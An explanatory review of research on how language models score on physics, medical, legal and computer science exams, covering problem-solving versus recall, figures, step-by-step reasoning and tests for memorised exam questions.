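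Still, the same questions tended to be hard in every language. When GPT-4o got an English question wrong all three times, it answered the translated versions correctly 18% of the time, compared with 82% when it had got the English question right all three times. It also often repeated the same mistake. Among questions it missed three times, it chose the same wrong option every time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from random choice among four wrong options. The study did not check whether students tend to choose the same wrong options.

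### Textbook problems in 2026

*Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026) reports the largest recent test on calculation problems. It used 1,203 odd-numbered problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, a popular textbook by Halliday, Resnick and Walker that covers mostly the same topics as Kortemeyer's course. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini attempted each problem five times without hints, and GPT-5 marked its answers against the book's. The researchers checked 600 of GPT-5's marks and found 14 mistakes.

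| Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| Text only | 96% |
| With images | 79% |
| Easy | 94% |
| Medium | 88% |
| Hard | 84% |

Accuracy varied little between broad topics, from 87% in optics to 93% in thermodynamics. The gap between text problems and problems with images was much larger in some chapters. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, o4-mini solved every text problem but only 46% of those with images. In the first chapter on waves, it solved 93% of text problems and 17% of those with images. Each of these chapters has ten or fewer problems with images, so the exact percentages for those problems are unreliable.

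Accuracy fell by only six percentage points from easy to medium problems. Bralin and Rebello conclude that the probability of a correct answer was 0.51 smaller for medium problems, but they had calculated the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds roughly halved. Their tests also did not account for images, so if harder problems have images more often, part of the decline comes from the images.

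The model scored 90%, far above the 55% that ChatGPT scored on homework problems in 2023 with hints and repeated attempts. But the two sets of problems differ, and solutions to such a popular textbook are probably in the training data.

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of models on a smaller set of undergraduate questions from University College London. People marked every solution against a mark scheme, and a correct number reached through flawed steps earned nothing, which rules out lucky answers like the five in Kortemeyer's exam. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored about 85% in both classical and quantum mechanics but only 56% in electromagnetism. A year later, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 99%, 100% and 98% in these subjects on 18 of the original 30 questions. With scores this high, the questions can hardly distinguish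 the best models any more.

In *When the Answer Is Free*, Will Yeadon (2026), a physicist at Durham University, judges that models can now solve the vast majority of problems a typical student will meet up to the end of a master's degree. He reports that GPT-3.5 scored 81% on questions for 16-year-olds in the UK, 63% on questions for 18-year-olds and 23% on university textbook questions. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 99%, 96% and 94%. The 23% is much lower than the marks Kortemeyer gave ChatGPT, which suggests that Kortemeyer's results depended heavily on the choice of problems and on the help he gave.

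Yeadon's figures do not include a separate score for master's courses, but a Yale study partly supports that part of his judgement. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine questions from six research benchmarks. Results on most of these benchmarks had suggested that models were still weak at advanced physics. For each answer marked wrong, the physicists decided whether the fault lay with the model, the marking, or the question and its official answer. They then corrected the marking, repaired or removed faulty questions, and tested the models again. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were as follows.

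| Benchmark | Content | Original score | Corrected score | Errors due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate problems | 83.0% | 92.1% | 1 of 22 |
| PHYBench | Problems up to Olympiad level | 26.5% | 90.2% | 3 of 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | Advanced problems | 13.0% | 94.6% | 0 of 74 |
| HLE-Physics | Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 8 of 98 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Theory of solids and liquids | 61.0% | 87.2% | 2 of 32 |
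| CritPt | Research-level problems | 32.3% | 87.5% | 5 of 26 |

Some of the marking errors were elementary. For the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), while the official answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but PHYBench's automatic marker gave no credit.

The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. For the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. Removing failed questions tends to raise a model's score, and any faulty questions the model passed stayed in. The last column is better evidence, because it shows that only 19 of 308 errors were really the model's. It also casts some doubt on the 90% in Bralin and Rebello's study, because they assumed that every answer in the textbook was correct.

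According to *ScienceArena* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. The best human contestant scored slightly less.

### Which of the 2023 errors have gone

The misconceptions disappeared from the FCI results within about two months. West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, gave the test to GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4. GPT-3.5 answered 15 of the 30 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 28, including all eight that Kortemeyer had linked to misconceptions. One of GPT-4's two wrong answers, about a box pushed against friction, would have been correct with air resistance. GPT-4 got the question right once West told it to ignore the air.

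West also described the figures in words, which may have made the test easier. GPT-4o, a later model, scored no more than 74% in any language when it had to read screenshots of the same test. GPT-4's 93% is therefore good evidence that it could apply Newton's laws to a situation described in words, but not that it could have taken the test as printed.

Arithmetic errors have become rare. Yeadon credits this partly to the calculators and algebra programs that models can now use. But the models in the Yale study answered the UGPhysics questions without tools, and Ansari and colleagues attributed only one of the 22 errors they examined on those questions to the model. Reasoning models can work through a calculation in many small steps, an approach similar to one Kortemeyer found helpful in 2023.

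Models from 2025 could still make mistakes on long numerical problems when the question left out a detail. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) asked o4-mini to plot the height of a small ball as it rolls down the inside of a spinning bowl. It produced the correct curve when the question said that the ball started at the rim. Without that detail, it usually made numerical errors that led to a wrong result. When part of the description was in a picture instead, it skipped the numerical calculation and only described the motion. The researchers ran each version five times, but they tested only this one problem.

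Repeated guessing after a correction is harder to judge, because researchers have not repeated Kortemeyer's conversations with newer models. The closest test, *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026), gave OpenAI's models a made-up chat in which the model had chosen one answer and the user then argued for another. Either answer could be wrong. One question was about the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp one metre high. The best answer is 3.4 metres per second, the speed of a rolling hollow sphere. A rolling solid ball would reach 3.7, and a ball sliding without friction would reach 4.4.

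GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting chose 3.4 in all 40 attempts at the plain question and in all 60 made-up arguments. The small model GPT-4.1-nano always chose 4.4 at first, but in the arguments its choices were spread almost evenly over the three options, as one would expect if it adopted one of the answers already in the chat. The study included only two physics questions, too few to show how common this is, but stronger reasoning clearly helped on this one.

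Kortemeyer (2023) put the figures into words, so his results did not show that models had trouble reading them. That difficulty became the models' main limitation in 2024 and early 2025, but the best models have since largely overcome it on undergraduate diagrams. Donaldson and colleagues wrote 15 new questions that required the diagram, on which Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in classical mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics. Models still have trouble with some pictures, as Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) found with an unpublished test of relative motion.

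Models have had more persistent trouble with directions in space. One of the London questions asks candidates to calculate how a magnetic field changes and then use the right-hand rule to say which way the resulting current flows. Almost every model up to early 2025 earned 10 of the 11 marks, losing the one for direction. Models from late 2025 got the direction right only some of the time. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake in West's test, on a question about a ball moving in a circle on a string that breaks when the ball is heading north. It correctly stated that the ball would carry on along a tangent to the circle, but gave the direction as east.

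Models also still make mistakes in the last step. In the FCI question about the two blocks, GPT-4 calculated everything correctly but then drew the wrong conclusion, much as ChatGPT had. In one of the advanced problems from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol had to add three numbers that describe the symmetry of certain diagrams. In all four attempts, it found the correct values of 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead.

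## Recall questions compared with problem-solving questions

Early studies in several subjects suggested that language models were better at recalling knowledge than at applying it. On the Minnesota law finals, ChatGPT mostly stated the rules correctly but often failed to apply them. In accounting, it got 69% of true-or-false questions right but only 29% of workout problems. Such comparisons don't isolate the difference between recall and application, because workout problems also involve more arithmetic and are harder to guess correctly. To measure that difference, researchers have to sort questions by which skill they require and then check how else the groups differ.

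### How large the gap was

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercise sessions in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. About 62% of the questions were multiple choice and the rest required a written answer. The researchers gave each model every question with eight different prompts and counted the most common result. GPT-4 scored 65.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%.

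Two specialists in the science of learning sorted 207 of these questions by Bloom's taxonomy. Most belonged to the four lower levels, from "remember" to "analyse". GPT-4 did better on the lowest levels than on questions that required application or analysis, but Borges and colleagues describe the decline as slight. Its size is uncertain because, with about 50 questions per level, each score would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

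The models also did better on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses and on open questions in 77%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 70% and 50%. Some of this gap comes from the marking. If a multiple-choice question had several correct options, the models earned credit for each correct pick and lost nothing for wrong ones, so picking every option would have earned full marks.

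Medical exams show a similarly small gap between levels of Bloom's taxonomy. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* divides 1,041 questions into 500 lower-order and 541 higher-order ones. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.4% on the lower-order questions and 79.3% on the higher-order ones. A year later, GPT-4o scored 87.2% and 84.7%. The gap shrank from 4.1 to 2.5 points, but neither gap is statistically significant with this many questions. GPT-4's scores varied more between medical fields, ranging on lower-order questions from 80% in gynaecology and obstetrics to 88% in preventive medicine.

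Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, compared GPT-4 with students at different stages of a psychology degree. In summer 2023, they submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 scripts under invented student names to five take-home exams at the University of Reading. The markers did not know about the study and flagged only four scripts as suspicious. On average, the others scored just over half a degree class (a full class is ten percentage points) higher than the students' work.

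In each of the four first- and second-year modules, GPT-4's median mark was almost certain to beat that of an equally large group of students drawn at random, but in the final-year module it did so in only 19% of draws. Scarfe and colleagues note that this would fit a weakness in abstract reasoning, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from it because they submitted only three scripts to that module.

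Their caution is justified. Three randomly chosen students would have done worse than GPT-4 about 19% of the time, so its result is not clearly different from that of three ordinary students. The essay format cannot explain GPT-4's poor result, because GPT-4 easily beat students in a second-year module with the same format. The students also took the exams at home, so they may have used AI themselves.

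Overall, the gap between models' scores on recall and problem-solving questions in 2023 was large in subjects with long calculations and small in medicine, where questions classed as higher-order often need only one or two inferences.

### Why longer solutions fail more often

A language model is trained repeatedly on facts that are common in textbooks and on websites, such as Newton's second law. A problem that applies the law to a new situation with new numbers may not appear in the training text, in which case the model has to work out the solution.

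How familiar a question is matters more than whether it tests recall or problem-solving. A standard textbook problem may be easier for a model than an obscure fact, and a model that solves a familiar problem may get a reworded version wrong.

A multi-step solution also gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability r, that mistakes in different steps are independent, and that every step has to be right. The probability of a correct solution with n steps is

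$$P = r^n$$

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves an eight-step problem 66% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99% raises that to 92%.

| Steps in the solution | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 66% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95.1% |

If a recall question counts as a single step, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time scores 29 points lower on eight-step problems than on recall questions. At 99% per step, the gap is only 7 points, because the improvement adds 4 points to the recall score and 26 to the eight-step score. A gap as wide as the one in 2023 can therefore close quickly without any change in how the model solves problems. The gap reappears with longer solutions. At 99% per step, a model would still fail about two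 in five 50-step problems, but few exam questions are that long.

Real solutions don't follow this formula exactly. Mistakes are not independent, because a candidate who misreads the question gets many steps wrong at once. Two mistakes can also cancel each other out. Other mistakes lead to an impossible result, such as a negative mass, or to a number that is not among the options, and the candidate can then go back and correct them.

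The medical results show that a real exam can fit the simple model poorly. GPT-4 answered 83.4% of the lower-order questions correctly. If each of those takes one step, a question with two such steps should have a success rate of about 70%. GPT-4 scored 79.3% on the higher-order questions, which corresponds to only about 1.3 steps. Either these questions required little more than recall, or the answer options and case details helped GPT-4 recover from mistakes.

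The formula fits better when a question gives credit only if several judgements are all correct, as in the LEXam questions that offered every combination of five legal statements as an answer. It also helps explain why strong models still lose marks in physics after doing most of the work correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, lost marks when it combined three correct numbers in the wrong way.

### What written working adds

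A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer with a single letter, it must complete all the steps within that computation. If it writes the steps out, each intermediate result becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that writing out the steps lets models solve problems they otherwise could not.

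Borges and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 55.9% on university questions when they simply asked the questions and 65.1% when they asked it to reason step by step first. For open questions, the simple prompt was only an instruction to solve them, so GPT-4 could still write out its reasoning. The benefit of written reasoning may therefore be larger than nine points.

The marking may have had the opposite effect, because GPT-4 also marked the open answers. In 11 courses where teaching staff also marked a sample, GPT-4 gave its own step-by-step answers an average of 70.9%, while the staff gave them 63.5%. Open questions made up 38% of the total, so if GPT-4 marked the simple answers accurately, an error of this size would account for only about three of the nine points of improvement.

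By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) found almost no benefit from adding "Solve it step by step" to the prompt. But in both conditions the models could write out a solution before being asked for the final answer in a second message, so the experiment tested the effect of the instruction rather than the effect of writing out a solution.

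Reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt because their training rewards correct answers, which makes successful chains of steps more likely. Ku notes that this training also leads models to backtrack, check their own steps and try other approaches. Correcting mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If a model gets 95% of its steps right at first and then fixes four out of five mistakes, 99% of its steps end up correct.

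Ku tested how this reasoning affects performance on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an entrance exam for American law schools, and presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The LSAT comes close to testing problem-solving without recall because it requires no legal knowledge. Candidates answer reading comprehension questions about a passage and logical reasoning questions that involve, for example, finding an argument's hidden assumption or judging what follows from a set of statements.

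The main test was the April 2025 LSAT, with 50 questions in logical reasoning and 27 in reading comprehension. The developers of all eight models had stopped collecting training text before the test was released. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly when Ku simply asked for the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one. Earlier, GPT-4 had scored 163 and GPT-3.5 149 on the LSAT, which has a maximum score of 180.

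Ku could switch off the thinking phase, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, only in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Doing so lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly in logical reasoning, as would be expected if writing out the steps mainly helps with multi-step inference. Both models scored 98–99% with the thinking phase on, so accuracy was still around 90% after the largest drop, but there were several times as many wrong answers.

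The experiment measures only part of what reasoning training contributes. Switching off the thinking phase leaves the model's training unchanged, and the model can still reason in its visible answer unless the prompt forbids it. The large improvement from GPT-4 to these models may also have other causes, because developers changed much more than the thinking phase between the two generations.

Writing out steps is not enough if the steps are poor. Ku also tested two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They wrote out their reasoning in the same format but scored only 56% and 53%. One question asked which assumption an argument about playing cards and paper currency depended on. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the assumption that the cards were made of paper. The smaller model instead reasoned at length about whether playing cards had been available in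 Massachusetts before 1690, and chose the wrong answer.

In a pilot study, Ku then trained a program to score the quality of the reasoning. The smaller model wrote five solutions to each question, and the program picked the one it scored highest. This improved the smaller model's results, again mostly in logical reasoning. The scores used to train the program averaged 0.89 for reasoning that led to the right answer and 0.47 for reasoning that led to a wrong one. This gap doesn't measure reasoning quality alone, because half of the available points were for correct verdicts on the answer options. A solution that reached the right answer would usually have earned many of those points regardless of its reasoning.

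### Difficulty, length and figures

Problem-solving questions differ from recall questions in other ways that could explain the lower scores. They are often harder for students too. At EPFL, instructors rated the difficulty of 376 questions from bachelor's courses. GPT-4's accuracy was 38 points lower on "very hard" questions than on "very easy" ones, and 11.5 points lower on "hard" questions than on "easy" ones. If application questions are harder on average than recall questions, some of the gap in scores between Bloom levels is due to difficulty.

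Difficulty is only part of the explanation, though. Borges and colleagues had student results for 197 questions, and GPT-4 generally did well where students did well. But on some questions where students averaged between 50% and 90%, GPT-4's answers were mostly or entirely wrong. These questions typically required mathematical derivations and long calculations. A model with a small chance of error at each step will often fail such a question, even though a student who can do each step may find it laborious but not especially hard.

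GPT-4 did better on master's questions than on bachelor's questions, because the bachelor's courses in the sample had more mathematical derivations and the master's courses had more text and code. Human markers gave its step-by-step answers 37% in Analysis I, a mathematics course, and 81% in a course on machine learning for physicists.

On newer exams, how hard a question is for people only moderately predicts how hard it is for models. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested 12 versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on the January 2026 Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The share of people who got a question right had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the share of model versions that did. The correlation may be this low partly because all 12 versions got the same 81%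 of questions right, which leaves little variation.

There is only weak evidence for question length as another possible explanation, since length made no significant difference to GPT-4 on medical exams. For models, the number of steps in the solution probably matters more, and it doesn't always increase with length. A one-line mathematics problem may take a page to solve, and a long description of a patient may lead to a question about one fact.

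Figures have a much larger effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four reasoning models in October 2025 on 433 four-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 exams in electrical and computer engineering. The models answered every question in Persian and in English, and 171 of the questions depended on a figure, such as a circuit diagram or a waveform.

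Grok 4 scored 8 points lower on electrical engineering than on computer engineering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points lower. The gap may be due to figures, which were in 61% of the electrical engineering questions and 23% of the computer engineering questions.

| Model | Computer engineering | Electrical engineering | All questions without a figure | All questions with a figure | Electrical engineering without a figure |
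|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 73.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.9% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 87.0% |
| Grok 4 | 75.1% | 67.2% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.9% | 63.7% | 82.8% | 53.5% | 80.1% |

After adjustment for subject, the odds of a correct answer were 0.30 times as high for questions with a figure as for those without one. This would lower a model's chance of answering correctly from 83% to about 59%, for example. After adjustment for figures, electrical engineering was no harder than computer engineering. The odds ratio for electrical relative to computer engineering rose from 0.70 to 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.56). On questions without figures, all four models scored between 80% and 87% in both subjects.

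A researcher who had compared only the two subjects might have concluded that some models could not solve circuit problems. Comparing recall with problem-solving questions could lead to the same mistake, because questions that ask for a calculation are more likely to include a picture, such as a circuit diagram, than questions that ask for a definition. In physics, too, o4-mini did much better on text problems than on those with images.

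The study cannot show whether the models misread the figures or whether questions with figures were also harder in other ways. For example, every electronics question had a figure, so there were no electronics questions without figures for comparison. The scores may also be higher than the models would get on a closed-book exam. The questions and answers were public, and the researchers used the models through the search service Perplexity without switching off web search.

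García-Hidalgo's results help separate the two explanations. The odds of a correct answer on image questions were 0.33 times those on other questions when the models received the images, and 0.11 times when they did not. The models therefore got useful information from the images, but this did not close the gap. The best version scored 94.8% on the exams overall, and image questions were one of the few remaining types on which models did clearly worse.

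Diagrams may also explain part of the gap between subjects on a Japanese licensing exam for pharmacists. In *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity)*, four leading models averaged 51% in chemistry and 76% in physics, but more than 80% in every other subject. Three models answered more than 90% of the text-only questions correctly. On questions with diagrams, the models that could process images averaged 51%, and the best scored 77%. Newer models had improved at calculations but still did poorly on questions that included a chemical structure.

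Figures do not account for the whole gap, however. Borges and colleagues removed all questions that depended on diagrams or plots, but GPT-4 still did worse on harder questions and on those that required application or analysis.

### Computer science exams from 2024 to 2026

When EPFL announced the study in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), its researchers already expected newer models to score higher. Computer science exams show how quickly scores rose, because they have long included both definition questions and problems that require several steps.

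In mid-2024, models were still far from reliable on such exams. Gabay and colleagues randomly selected 200 questions from exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018 on data structures, which are ways of organising data so that a program can find and change it quickly. They asked each question five times. GPT-4o answered 57% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 62%, while random guessing would give 28%. On short-answer questions without options, GPT-4o scored 47% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%.

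The differences between topics fit the pattern at EPFL. Both models scored between 65% and 80% on arrays and linked lists, which are basic ways of storing a sequence of items, but only 34% to 40% on amortised analysis. This method averages the time an operation takes over a long series, because an operation that is usually fast may occasionally be slow. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the basic topics appear more often in training text and that amortised analysis requires more mathematical reasoning. Only 14 questions covered amortised analysis, so the exact scores are uncertain.

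Models improved considerably over the following months. *From Struggle (06-2024) to Mastery (02-2025) LLMs Conquer Advanced Algorithm Exams* (2026) reports that the newest models matched top students on a demanding university algorithms exam, both in Romanian and in English translation. They handled complex, multi-step problems but still had difficulty with graphs (networks of connected points).

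By October 2025, the four models in the Iranian study were scoring between 81% and 87% on data structures and algorithms. The questions came from an entrance exam for doctoral students, but there were only 39, and the models may have searched the web. The difference from the Tel Aviv scores is therefore only a rough measure of improvement, but it is large enough to show that the 2024 scores were not a lasting limit on problem-solving.

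By 2026, models often did very well on tasks that combine many steps. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave five AI systems the tests and exam from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. In object-oriented programming, programs are built from objects that combine data with the operations on it. The researchers presented the tasks in Estonian without special prompts and graded the answers by the same criteria as the students' work.

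All five systems, which included ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored higher than the average student, and most results were better than in the previous year's test. The systems often got full marks on the longer programming tests, for which students have 105 minutes. In one of these tests, candidates write a program for renting out computers, with several connected parts that must meet detailed requirements.

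The remaining weaknesses extended beyond problem-solving. The systems still had trouble with interfaces and abstract classes, two ways of specifying what a group of objects must be able to do. In one sample exam question, the task is to choose the word that completes a short piece of code listing two operations without defining how they work. The answer is "interface", because an abstract class would need an extra keyword before each operation. Answering correctly takes little more than knowing this rule of the language and noticing that it applies.

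Other exam questions require candidates to find every fault in a program. In one example, a program should divide 1 by 2 and show 0.5 on the screen, but nothing appears. One reason is that the program sends its output to a file. Even without that fault, it would show 0.0, because Java drops the fractional part when it divides one whole number by another. Candidates have to judge a list of possible explanations and justify each verdict.

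The systems also occasionally wrote programs that did not compile, meaning the computer could not translate them into a form it can run. Under the course rules, such a program scores zero even if the rest of it is correct. Students can run their programs during the test and fix these errors before they submit.

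## Altered and unseen questions

Many of the exams in these studies were already online, often with an answer key, when developers collected their models' training text. Some scores may therefore reflect contamination, the presence of exam questions or their answers in that text. If a passage appears many times in the training text, a model can learn to continue it almost word for word. When the passage is a question followed by its answer, the model may later give that answer without working it out, and it would receive the same mark as if it had.

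Contamination is a concern because a model can get credit for recognising a particular question. Knowledge of the subject also comes from the training text, but it isn't contamination. A model that can state that cells need folate to make DNA, for example, has learned something a medical student should know too.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training text for exam questions, because developers seldom publish it. Even a developer's own search, like OpenAI's for the bar exam questions, can miss a paraphrase or a forum discussion of the same question. Researchers therefore test for memorization in three main ways that don't require access to the training text.

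To check whether a model is recalling an exam question, researchers can rewrite it so that it tests the same principle in different words. A model that only remembers the original should then do worse, but its score may also fall because the new version is harder. Researchers can also keep the question and change the options so that the familiar answer is no longer there. This prevents the model from giving a memorised answer, but it also changes the task. Or they can use an exam that had not been published by the model's training cutoff. A high score on such an exam cannot come from remembering its questions, though it doesn't show how much memory raised scores on older exams.

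### The same principle in a new question

An isomorphic question tests the same principle as another question but has a different story, numbers or wording. For example, a question about which of two balls of different weight lands first could become one about two suitcases.

The Force Concept Inventory is an obvious candidate for this test because it dates from 1992 and physics teachers use it widely. In *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics?*, the Edinburgh physicists Reid and Galloway put each of its 30 questions to two models ten times. ChatGPT-4o scored 69%, the same as in the earlier multilingual study, and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 86%. To check whether the models had memorized the test, they wrote isomorphic versions of five questions that had no diagrams and did not depend on other questions. In their conclusions, they describe models as almost flawless on basic introductory physics and do not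 attribute this to memory.

Five questions are too few to show whether a model has memorised the original answers, even if it answers each question many times. If a model got four of the five new versions right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on such questions would run from 38% to 96%. One new version that happened to be harder than its original could lower the score by 20 percentage points, the same drop as losing one memorised answer. A single reworded problem, such as the thermodynamics problem that ChatGPT solved in Kortemeyer's exam but not in his homework, is even weaker evidence.

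Newton, Summers and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?*, rewrote far more questions. They started with public sample papers for the British medical licensing exam (100 questions) and USMLE Step 1 (119 questions). Three team members each wrote a new version of every British question, changing as much as possible while testing the same knowledge. They could change the patient, the wording, the options and their order. Doctors or a subject expert then checked the new versions.

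In May 2024, GPT-4o got 93 or 94 of the 100 original British questions right (the paper gives both figures) and 93, 91 and 95 right in the three rewritten versions. For 85% of the questions, its answers were correct in all four versions. A loss of two or three points could go unnoticed in a test this size, but a large one could not, so GPT-4o's score evidently did not depend on the published wording.

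The team also rewrote 27 of the Step 1 questions. GPT-4o got 20 of the originals right and 23, 19 and 23 of the new versions. The slight rise means little, because the researchers had deliberately included five picture questions that GPT-4o had failed. Its answers vary enough between attempts that it could get some of those right by chance.

Even a large set of rewritten questions cannot completely rule out memorisation, because a model may match a reworded case to one in its training data.

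### Taking the right answer away

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed a harsher change that works in any subject. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice. A candidate can no longer pick a remembered answer and has to rule out every other option.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on 100 questions from MedQA. A clinician kept the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was now correct. Six models answered both versions of each question, writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini. It fell by 38 points for Llama-3.3-70B and by between 26 and 37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but the paper's text and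 table differ on how much each of those three lost.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning stays the same. But removing the right answer changes the task. A medical question often asks for the best next step, and a candidate who sees it among the options can choose it without being sure that every alternative is wrong. When it is missing, the candidate has to be sure. The clinician's check ensured that the new answer key was correct, but not that the new questions were as easy as the old ones.

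People find this format harder too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer, a loss of about a third of their correct answers. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost about a tenth and a sixth of theirs, and the other four models lost between 30% and 47%. The comparison is rough because the students had different questions, but it suggests that the format alone could account for the reasoning models' losses and much of the other models' losses.

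A proper control would give people the same altered questions, but none of these studies did so. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2024) explain that they left people out because "None of the above" was the right answer to all 100 altered questions, and a person would soon notice. The models received each question separately, so they could not use this pattern. An exam in which "None of the above" is right only some of the time would avoid this problem.

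Most of the fall probably has nothing to do with remembered questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues altered questions from MMLU, which has been public for years, and 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. On average, models lost 57% of their correct answers on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exams. Memory cannot explain the 50% loss, because no model had seen those questions. The researchers interpret the seven-point gap as a sign of contamination, which is plausible, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

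Some models seem to avoid or favour options such as "None of the answers is correct" regardless of the question. When such an option became the right choice on the unpublished exams in Spanish, GPT-3.5 fell from 68% to 10%, although random guessing would have scored at least 25%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid these options because they are seldom correct in ordinary exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in MediPhi, a small medical model. Its score on the Polish final medical exam rose from 33% to 61% after the same kind of change, because it favoured the new option.

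Extra training on questions with a "none of the above" option also helps. After Tam and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3 8B on such questions, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right and stayed at about 63% on ordinary questions. Part of the gain came from the model choosing the option more often, since its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when the option was wrong.

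Scores on altered questions also depend on how the model is asked to answer. In the radiotherapy study, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 24% on the altered mathematical questions with a simple prompt and 68% when the prompt asked it to explain its reasoning and work step by step. Its training text was the same both times. Working out the answer first makes it easy to notice that the correct one is not among the options. This is probably also why Tam and colleagues found that scores fell much less in mathematics than in business ethics.

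The newest models lose less accuracy when questions are altered. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) altered 100 MedQA questions and gave them to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models chose a wrong option on 6% to 18% of these questions.

| Study | Questions | Test taker | Original | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment cited by Tam and colleagues | Multiple-choice test | Students | 61.4% | 41.8% |
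| Tam and colleagues | MMLU | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Unpublished Spanish exams | GPT-4o | 84% | 69% |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Unpublished Spanish exams | o3-mini | 93% | 79% |
| Bedi and colleagues | MedQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| Bedi and colleagues | MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| Lasik and colleagues | Polish final medical exam | Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 52.8% |
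| Afrasyab | MedQA | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% |
| Afrasyab | MedQA | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% |
| Afrasyab | MedQA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% |

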